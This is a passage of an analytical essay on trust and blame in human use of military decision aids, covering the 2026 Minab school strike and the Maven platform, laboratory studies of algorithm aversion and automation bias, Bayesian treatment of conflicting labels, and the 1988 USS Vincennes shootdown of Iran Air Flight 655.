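Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Anyone with satellite images can check the fence and the play area. The 2019 note rests on one news investigation, and the reports of ignored warnings rest on three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Several outlets repeated CNN's report, including The New Arab in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), but their articles do not independently confirm it.

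### Who blamed what

President Trump at first blamed Iran, on 7 March according to ProPublica, which notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was more cautious. By then, a week after the strike, analysts had completed the two stages of damage assessment that pointed to an American missile, though there is no public evidence that anyone had told the president. In June, Common Dreams reports, Trump remarked that "mistakes are made". In July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence might have been the cause, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive and suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be "AI generated".

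The table lists the main attributions in order. The last column is inference, because most of the people are anonymous and none has described their motives.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they blamed | Whom the explanation suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | President Trump | Iran | The whole US government |
| 11 March | Unnamed US officials | Outdated intelligence | Commanders, if the fault lies with the agency that kept the records |
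| 18 March | Unnamed sources in Semafor | People, not AI | Maven's supporters and suppliers |
| Late June | People familiar with the investigation, through Bloomberg | A missed note and unconnected databases | Anyone in office in 2026, since the faults go back years |
| 7 July | Three sources, through CNN | Commanders who bypassed warnings | Intelligence analysts |
| September | Officials involved in the internal review, through Bloomberg | Stale data, old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI | Nobody in particular |
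| September | Palantir | Something other than its software | Palantir |

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company has contracts to protect, but its claim fits most of what has come out. The claim still leaves open whether the software contributed to the strike, because software that works exactly as designed can contribute to a disaster if it delivers old records faster than anyone can check them.

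Apart from the claim about Iran, the explanations mostly don't contradict each other, because they describe different points in the same chain of events. People mainly disagree about which link to call the cause, and their choice usually depends on what they think should have been normal. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Seen this way, the AI is a detail in a longer record of preventable errors by the same institution.

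Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, also blames people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people to fill targeting posts in 2017. Shanahan has an obvious reason to defend the program he built, but his complaint about staffing is specific and can be checked.

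The effect of the staffing cuts is harder to assess. Before the war, Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one full-time employee, according to Harici. The specialists might well have asked what stood next to the base, but no published evidence indicates that the nine who were cut would have seen this file, or that hurried commanders who did not heed the database would have listened to them.

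Headlines about the September findings simplified them. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, names only AI as the cause in its title, but the article lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, which is also a human behaviour. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had described an immediate rush to blame AI and argued that it was mistaken. At least in public, much of the blame initially fell on AI, which is the opposite of what a moral crumple zone would predict.

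### Too much trust, or warnings passed over?

One interpretation is that the people who used Maven trusted it too much. They may have expected a modern platform that draws on satellites and intelligence reports to detect a playground. If nothing on the screen marked the target as doubtful, they may have assumed that someone or something had checked it. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

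The evidence for this is thin. Officials involved in the internal review spoke of over-reliance on AI, and Erfan wrote in summary that the platform was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps, and that Centcom failed to check the DIA's data against that of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. But people can move too fast without believing that the machine has done the checking, and no user has said publicly that they expected Maven to catch stale records.

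The other reading is that the automated part of the system correctly warned that the data was old, and commanders overrode the warnings. This has more direct support, from CNN's three sources, and it is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI in targeting. On this reading, the error was detrimental overriding, in the terms used earlier for advice.

Still, the commanders could have believed every warning and gone ahead because checking would take time. A hypothetical strike list shows why this might have seemed reasonable. Suppose the list has 1,000 targets, the database marks the records for 500 of them as out of date, and five of those 500 have become civilian buildings. All 500 warnings are accurate, because those records really are old. Yet an officer who ignores any one of them has a 99% chance of hitting a military target.

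Now suppose that rechecking a target takes an analyst one hour. Fifty analysts could clear all 500 in ten hours each. Ignoring the warnings saves those ten hours and costs five strikes on civilian buildings, one of which might be a school. The warnings are weak evidence about any single target and very strong evidence that the list as a whole contains mistakes. A commander who considers targets one at a time will tend to miss this. (The real proportions are unknown, and so is the time a recheck takes.)

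Both readings can be true, most easily if they describe different people. The warnings were reportedly in MIDB and MARS, where officers develop targets. Those who approved the list there could have seen the warnings and gone ahead anyway. Someone working in Maven later in the process may have received an approved target with no warning attached and assumed it was sound. Whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings is probably the most important fact still missing. If it did, the over-trust reading is much weaker, because users had been told that the data was old. If it didn't, the display is partly at fault, and users had much less chance of catching the error.

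A commander who has just read that a record is ten years out of date could hardly also be relying on the machine to point that out. The commander might still have hoped that a later step would catch any real problem, while the people responsible for those later steps may have been counting on the commander to catch it.

Maven could also have made the difference without anyone misjudging it. Under the test from the previous section, it did so if the same outcome would not have occurred without it. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, American forces without Maven might have struck about 100 targets on the first day, and a low-priority naval base with an unrefreshed record might not have been among them. Analysts might then have looked at it again before it was struck. But planners can prepare a strike on a base years ahead without any AI, because a base doesn't move, so it might have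 been on the first day's list regardless. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

The legal position is clearer than the cause of the strike. As Just Security points out, commanders cannot delegate verification, and this holds whether they trusted the machine too much or ignored what it displayed.

### What Central Command changed

Centcom responded by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg on 22 September, reports that Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the Maven platform. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

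Some of this would plausibly have helped at Minab. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, might have found the play area that had been on Google Earth for nine years. A flag on a specific building ("this looks like a school") is much harder to ignore than a general notice that Iranian records are old. In the invented example, such flags would separate the five dangerous targets from the other 495.

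Pentagon officials acknowledge that Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases, so a wrong record can survive and reappear elsewhere. If the second reading of the strike is right, a lack of warnings was not the problem, and better flags will do little good if commanders can still approve a list without addressing them. Reports on the new procedures don't make clear whether commanders can do so. On the first reading, too, there is a risk that analysts who know Maven looks for anomalies will treat an unflagged target as cleared, even when the software had no recent data to check.

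There is no good evidence that trust in Maven fell within the military. The Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March, while the investigation was under way, a status that Hudson says is meant to secure its funding and spread its use across the military. The September changes then expanded its role. Suspicion was common outside the armed forces. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to question the use of AI in the strikes, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged that no targeting decision rest solely on automated recommendations.

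Procurement decisions are a poor measure of what users think, though. The new status may have been in preparation long before the strike, and analysts who have lost confidence in Maven may have to keep using it because no other method is as fast. A better test would compare how often analysts rechecked or rejected Maven's output before and after 28 February, and ideally how often they were right to do so. If Centcom has those figures, it has not released them.

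## How trust falls after a machine makes a mistake

Most of what researchers know about trust after a machine's mistake comes from laboratory experiments in which students or online volunteers work with an aid, see it make an error, and then decide whether to keep using it. They usually find that one visible error can outweigh many successes. Some of this loss of trust seems to come from prejudice against machines, and some is a reasonable adjustment to evidence that the aid is less reliable than it had appeared, but the experiments often can't separate the two.

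### The early experiments

After having students search slides for a camouflaged soldier, Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people tend to expect near-perfect performance from a machine, an expectation psychologists now call the perfect automation schema. When a machine overlooks a soldier, it contradicts this belief, whereas people already expect colleagues to miss things sometimes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) describes three more studies with similar slides. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but they came to distrust it after watching it make errors, even when it was reliable.

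Madhavan and colleagues (2006) studied which errors reduce trust the most. Their participants looked for targets with an aid that missed either easy targets or difficult ones, and a second experiment added false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often, including on difficult trials. They presumably reasoned that an aid that can't find an obvious target can't find a hidden one either. That inference is fair for a person but weaker for a machine, because machines often fail at tasks people do well and succeed at tasks people do badly.

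In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the problem and produced its best-known evidence. In their first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They forecast how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile among their classmates, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some people first practiced on 15 applicants and saw the true results beside the model's forecasts, their own or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new applicants.

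People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on the model, although its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The same thing happened in two studies where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and in another where they chose between the model and a stranger. One further study had no comparison group. The table gives people's confidence in each forecaster on a scale from 1 to 5, first for the control group and then for people who had watched both forecasters.

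| Study | Average error, model | Average error, human | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (361 people) | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.04, then 2.63 | 2.70, then 2.66 |
| 3a (410 people) | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 3.40, then 3.29 | 2.85, then 3.03 |
| 3b (1,036 people) | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 3.75, then 3.36 | 2.92, then 2.90 |
| 4 (354 people) | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.30, then 2.87 | 3.11, then 2.97 |

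Of those who watched both, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, though in study 3a this difference could have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues ran study 3b as a larger repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again.

The model was off by 23 percentiles on average, so people who expected better were right to lose some confidence in it. Their mistake was to then bet on someone worse. Participants also knew their own limits before they started, so they learned little from watching themselves err. In study 4, where the human was a stranger, people who saw only that person's forecasts did lose confidence in the person, from 3.11 to 2.79. The contrast between machine and human may therefore partly reflect how much people learned from watching each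 one. This doesn't fully explain the contrast, because seeing the human err still did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the human.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. If that were true, a past error would predict future performance better for a machine than for a person. The assumption is often true of an aid with fixed rules, until an engineer changes them.

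### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a small amount of arithmetic, which makes it easier to see how much a single error should matter. In their Beta model, a person keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures, and expected trust *T* is the share that successes make up:

*T* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

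The name comes from the Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 that has this average. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The two amounts can differ, so a person may count a failure more heavily than a success.

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 19 and *b* = 1, which gives a trust of 0.95, and each success adds 1.

| | A failure adds 1 | A failure adds 10 |
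|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Trust after it | 19/21, about 0.90 | 19/30, about 0.63 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.95 | 19 | 190 |
| Where trust settles if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time | 0.95 | about 0.66 |

When successes and failures are weighted equally, the failure lowers trust by about 0.045, while another success would have raised it by only about 0.002. The failure changes trust 19 times as much, even without any prejudice against machines, because an operator who already trusts an aid learns little from another success.

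Any prejudice would be in the second column. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time has about one chance in 17,000 of getting 190 outputs right in a row, so the operator's trust will almost never recover through such a run. Because an error has ten times the weight of a correct output, trust settles over many uses at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10), or about 0.66, and further experience with the same aid does not correct it.

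These weights are only illustrative. Guo and Yang estimated real ones from an experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector flagged possible threats and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. A program then searched for the four numbers (the starting values of *a* and *b* and the two weights) that made each person's ratings most probable. For most people, a failure weighed more than a success. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied an aid that diagnosed faults in a supervisory control task, and also found that failures changed trust more than correct recommendations did.

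Guo and Yang then tested the model by predicting each person's trust from the detector's record, that person's first ten ratings, one rating every ten trials after that, and the patterns of the other 38 people. The predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were more accurate than those of two older models. They did not fit some people whose trust swung widely, or four people who almost always reported very low trust.

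The model assumes that the aid's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether each output was right. Both assumptions are doubtful in combat. It also gives every failure the same weight for a given person, so it cannot represent Madhavan's finding about easy errors.

### What changes with modern AI

Recent experiments with generative AI mostly show that errors reduce use, but they make the reaction look less extreme. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool got it right. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

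Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just shown should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants bid far too little for the best version of the tool and nearly the right amount for the worst one. They seem to have been cautious in general and to have responded only weakly to extra errors. The comparison is rough, because participants would write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could get the same results. No group saw ten successes, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

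The tool made its errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that errors on simple diagrams would do more harm, but the bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after the easy errors. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, which found that people give lower estimates of a model's accuracy when it fails on an easy task. Perhaps easy errors now affect people's opinion of a machine more than their use of it. Obvious misses may also have been more striking to Madhavan's participants because they were searching for the targets themselves, whereas someone else had asked for the diagrams.

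People also have to learn of an error before it lowers their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In some groups the chatbot had been right in every earlier conversation, and in others it had always been wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so the bad record did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

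Participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The Beta model produces this pattern when trust begins near its maximum. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers. People followed the chatbots 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent, which does not suggest aversion to machines. But a record of being right only half the time, compared with a perfect record, reduced reliance on chatbots more than reliance on humans, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted.

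Surveys suggest that many people now expect errors from AI and take them calmly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements by language models, 49 per cent of respondents reported that their trust had not changed, 20 per cent that it had fallen a little and 31 per cent that it had fallen a lot. Some of those whose trust fell a lot had not known that such errors happen. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". People who never expected machines to be nearly perfect, a belief called the perfect automation schema, presumably have less trust to lose.

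Trust can recover without special effort, though often not completely. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people rated a robot lower after it let them down, and their ratings had only partly recovered by the end unless the robot explained itself.

Hardly any of these participants were soldiers. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, however, West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice almost equally often, about 45 per cent of the time. The results may therefore carry over at least to trainees.

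### False alarms and misses

An aid that watches for threats can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. In theory, false alarms should reduce a crew's compliance with the aid's alerts, while misses should reduce the crew's reliance on its silence, so they keep checking the raw data. Experiments only partly support this, because false alarms tend to reduce both compliance and reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for signs of a fault. Some worked without an aid, some had a perfect one, and others had an aid that was right in 60 per cent of the 80 trials and made only one kind of error.

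| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults it announced | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Students responded to a correct alert | 93 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Students' tracking error before any alert or fault | 243 | 182 |
| Students' ability to tell faults from normal readings (higher is better) | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The tracking error was surprising. The first aid never missed a fault, so students using it could have trusted its silence and concentrated on the joystick until it sounded. Instead, they steered clearly worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. They also steered worse than students whose aid missed faults, but that difference could have been due to chance.

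Dixon and colleagues interpret the extra watching as lost reliance, but it could also have been preparation. The aid sounded an alert in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them, so a student could expect to need to check the gauge within seconds.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students had to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3, after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When green cues were right 90 per cent of the time, students gave them weight if red cues were right 95 per cent of the time, but none if red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time. Making green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to red ones.

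In this experiment, both cues were visible and students learned the right answer after every trial. This weakens the explanation that false alarms are easier to notice than misses because a missed threat triggers no alert. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still give more attention to alerts, or that they fear overlooking a threat so much that any doubt about the aid makes them start checking. The checking did not help, and in every group students with the cue did worse than if they had simply obeyed it.

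The experiments probably understate how many false alarms crews face, because half the trials in both contained a real fault or target. Suppose instead that only 10 in 10,000 contacts are hostile, and that an aid correctly classifies 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 95 per cent of harmless ones. It will correctly flag nine or ten contacts and wrongly flag about 500, so about 98 per cent of its alerts will be false. A crew that learns to respond slowly to such alerts is right that most are false, but the delay makes the rare real one more dangerous.

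### How distrust spreads to parts that work

The students who ignored accurate green cues let their distrust of one kind of output spread to another kind from the same aid. Distrust can also spread between aids. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which an operator judges each aid on its own record, from system-wide trust, in which an error by one aid lowers trust in all of them. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) applies the idea of system-wide trust to a simulated flying task and describes the effects of both false alarms and misses as contagion.

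Distrust is likely to spread in this way with a military aid, because its user mostly sees the combined output. Suppose the invented warship's radar tracks are right 99 per cent of the time, the matching of transponder codes 98 per cent and the database of airline timetables 90 per cent. If the errors are independent and a label needs all three to be right, about 87 per cent of labels will be correct. Most of the errors come from the timetables. An operator who knows only that the aid is wrong about one time in eight may doubt the range reading, which is right 99 per cent of the time, as much as the label.

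Some distrust of the other components is reasonable if one company built and tested them all, or if they share data, because a failure in one is then evidence about the others. The operator needs to know which component failed and what it has in common with the rest, but can't learn either from a wrong label.

Distrust can also pass between people. *TIP* (2023) extends trust models to teams of several people and several robots. It borrows an idea from online marketplaces, where buyers can learn a seller's reputation without having dealt with that seller. An operator may therefore arrive on watch already distrusting an aid because of a story from another ship. In the Beta model, that operator would start with a larger *b*. Such stories probably overrepresent failures, since people rarely describe a shift on which the equipment worked.

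### When the machine gets the blame for a human error

If an operator misreads a track and believes the aid displayed the wrong label, the operator will probably count the episode as the aid's failure. In the Beta model, *b* then grows just as it would after a real fault. This could lower trust considerably. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, and the operator makes five mistakes when the aid is right and blames the aid for them, the operator counts 90 successes and 10 failures. With equal weights, trust settles at 0.90 instead of 0.95. If failures weigh ten times as much as successes, it settles at about 0.47 instead of 0.66.

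None of these experiments tests this directly, but there is indirect evidence that people misplace blame in both directions. Douer and Meyer (2022) found that operators tend to blame the automated system for poor results when their own abilities were the cause. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites work by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people often blamed themselves for a poor AI's failures and kept relying on it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of reactions to a chatbot's apologies for errors, between 4 and 12 per cent of responses attributed the error to the user.

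In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that was always wrong kept its influence as long as people didn't find out, so their trust depended on its perceived record rather than its real one. This gives some reason to think that people who wrongly believe an aid has failed would also trust it less. An officer who blames the display to avoid punishment may know that it was correct and may go on using it as before, but colleagues who hear only the excuse might stop using it.

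A fairly simple experiment could test whether blame alone lowers trust in a decision aid. Researchers would keep the aid's accuracy fixed, arrange for participants to make a mistake of their own, and tell half of them that the aid had caused it. If it does, that half should afterwards reject more of the aid's correct output than the other half.

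## How prior beliefs decide which output is accepted

Operators usually have some view of an aircraft before the aid labels it. They may have read an intelligence warning that morning or heard a colleague call the aircraft a fighter. They can reasonably let that view affect how far they believe the label, because even a very accurate aid is sometimes wrong. Judging how large the effect should be is hard, but probability theory gives a fairly exact answer.

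### How far a contrary label should change a belief

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so being 95 per cent sure is the same as odds of 19 to 1. When new evidence arrives:

*new odds* = *old odds* × *likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

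Suppose a warship operator is 95 per cent sure that an aircraft is hostile, but an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time labels it "not hostile". The aid gives that label to 5 per cent of hostile aircraft and 95 per cent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 5/95, or 1/19. Multiplying the operator's initial odds of 19 to 1 by 1/19 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the operator should be only 50 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile. The result changes a lot if the operator believes the aid is less accurate.

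| How accurate the operator takes the aid to be | Likelihood ratio | New odds that the aircraft is hostile | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 1/19 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1/4 | 4.75 to 1 | 83 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 2/3 | 12.7 to 1 | 93 per cent |
| 50 per cent (a coin toss) | 1 | 19 to 1 | 95 per cent |

An operator who stays at 93 per cent may be unbiased, because that is the correct answer if the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time near a busy airport. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator has underrated it, possibly because of a long-standing distrust of the equipment that has nothing to do with this aircraft.

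Confirmation bias is the more specific tendency to rate the same aid as accurate when it agrees with the operator and as inaccurate when it doesn't. Suppose the operator is already 95 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile, and treats a "hostile" label as 95 per cent accurate and a "not hostile" label as 60 per cent accurate. If two equally good aids disagree, their labels should cancel out and leave the operator at 95 per cent. Instead, the conflicting labels raise the odds to 19 × 19 × 2/3, or about 241 to 1, making the operator 99.6 per cent sure.

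An unexpected label can be evidence of a fault. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the aid has a fault that makes its labels no better than coin tosses. A "not hostile" label should then leave the operator 67 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile, and it raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 37 per cent. So people who start to suspect a machine when it contradicts them may be reasoning well. But they should then also doubt what the same machine displayed earlier, including anything that helped convince them that the aircraft was hostile.

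### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded its measurements on tape, so investigators could compare them with what the crew reported. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his superiors General George Crist, the head of Centcom, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments.

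The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim another that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

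Past experience also suggested that the aircraft was military, though less strongly than it seemed. American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look threatening, so these figures are poor evidence of what usually took off from Bandar Abbas. Ten civilian flights were due to leave there that day.

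Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, and climbed towards the Vincennes along a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide. An operator on the ship gave it the default label "unknown-assumed enemy". The ship's identification supervisor then queried its transponder with a device that picks up replies from a distance the operator sets. The setting doesn't follow the aircraft, and the supervisor apparently left it on the airfield for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions were also carrying signals farther than normal, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The reply was in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

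The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. One officer saw the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked contacts, began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

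| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only Mode III, code 6760, as the control tower had assigned | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the corridor, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

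### Scenario fulfillment and simpler explanations

Because the testimony and the tapes disagreed sharply, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. The coordinator was sure the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack, and an attacking fighter would be expected to dive. On this account, he perceived a dive although his console showed a rising altitude.

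This is plausible but hard to test, and the two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. Fogarty wrote only that such distortion "may have played a major role", and he also gave more ordinary explanations. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have taken it for altitude. Or he might have mixed up range and altitude on his screen. Either mistake would have been easy, since at 12 miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet.

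Someone may also have read another aircraft's numbers. The airliner's track number was first 4474 and later 4131. About two minutes before the missile launch, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away that was flying at 448 knots, and at least one operator called up that number. The aircraft's speed was close to the 445 knots the crew reported. The similarity may be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131.

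Witnesses' memories are weak evidence of what they read before the captain fired. Fogarty concluded that the 7,800 feet one crew member recalled was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

Other people's failure to check the first wrong report is better documented than what caused the report. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without looking at the console directly in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted they had reached that conclusion independently.

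Matching reports are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose each person's report of a descent is right 80 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, four independent reports would bring the odds to 256 to 1. If the other three people are repeating the first, the odds are still only 4 to 1, and a listener who treats all four reports as independent will be far too confident.

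Some other evidence was also weaker than it looked. The aircraft ignored every radio warning, but Fogarty thought an airline pilot busy with take-off probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. An airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker to stay silent. The lack of radar signals also did little to identify the aircraft, because F-14s can fly with their radar off and none of the three American ships nearby detected the airliner's weather radar.

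Two crew members of one of those ships, USS Sides, recalled judging the same aircraft to be a pilgrim flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. This suggests that people with less reason to expect an attack could tell from the evidence that the aircraft was not attacking. It doesn't prove that the Vincennes crew should have known, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

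### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, which military aircraft can also send. Operators labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. The investigation does not support the claim, sometimes made in recent papers on military AI, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

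Aegis displayed accurate measurements, and several people misread them or never looked. It did not recommend holding fire, so the shootdown is not a clear case of people rejecting correct advice. Nothing in the testimony quoted above suggests that anyone distrusted Aegis. Rogers relied on spoken reports because he considered his operators better than he was at reading the consoles.

It is also unclear whether reading the data correctly would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information Aegis generated. Crist called the adviser's last report of a rapid descent possibly "pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Iranian fighters sometimes sent civilian codes.

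Some invented numbers illustrate how all three could be reasonable. Suppose Rogers was 95 per cent sure that the aircraft was hostile, and that 20 per cent of attackers and 95 per cent of airliners would be climbing at that point. Learning that the aircraft was climbing should have lowered his belief to 80 per cent. If 30 per cent of attackers and 95 per cent of airliners would send only a civilian code, learning the code should have lowered it further, to about 56 per cent. That would have been a strong reason to check again, but far from proof that the aircraft was civilian, and Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

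### The first accounts, the blame and the displays

The government's first account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was outside its normal corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. That speed matches the crew's figure of 445 knots, not the speed recorded on the tapes. Analysts did not send their first results from the tapes until 8 July, so Crowe was probably relying in good faith on what the ship had reported.

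The Navy had worried that people would blame Aegis, an expensive and controversial system. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed instead. The Navy had an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence for it was good, since witnesses on the USS Sides confirmed both the transponder code and the climb.

Blame for the error did not lead to punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser who had failed to check the altitude, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled it on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it. The US government later admitted that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters.

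Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but both he and Crowe criticised the design. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to check a small readout on a console. After visiting a replica of the control room, Crowe wrote that captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He suggested adding a simple sign for "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. Fogarty also recommended finding a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft, which might have prevented the false F-14 report.

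The case therefore belongs to two rows of the earlier table of errors, reading and display. Carlucci's response covered both. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy was to modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Changing the displays seems more useful, because a clear arrow would help any tired and frightened person, even one who had passed the tests.

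### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

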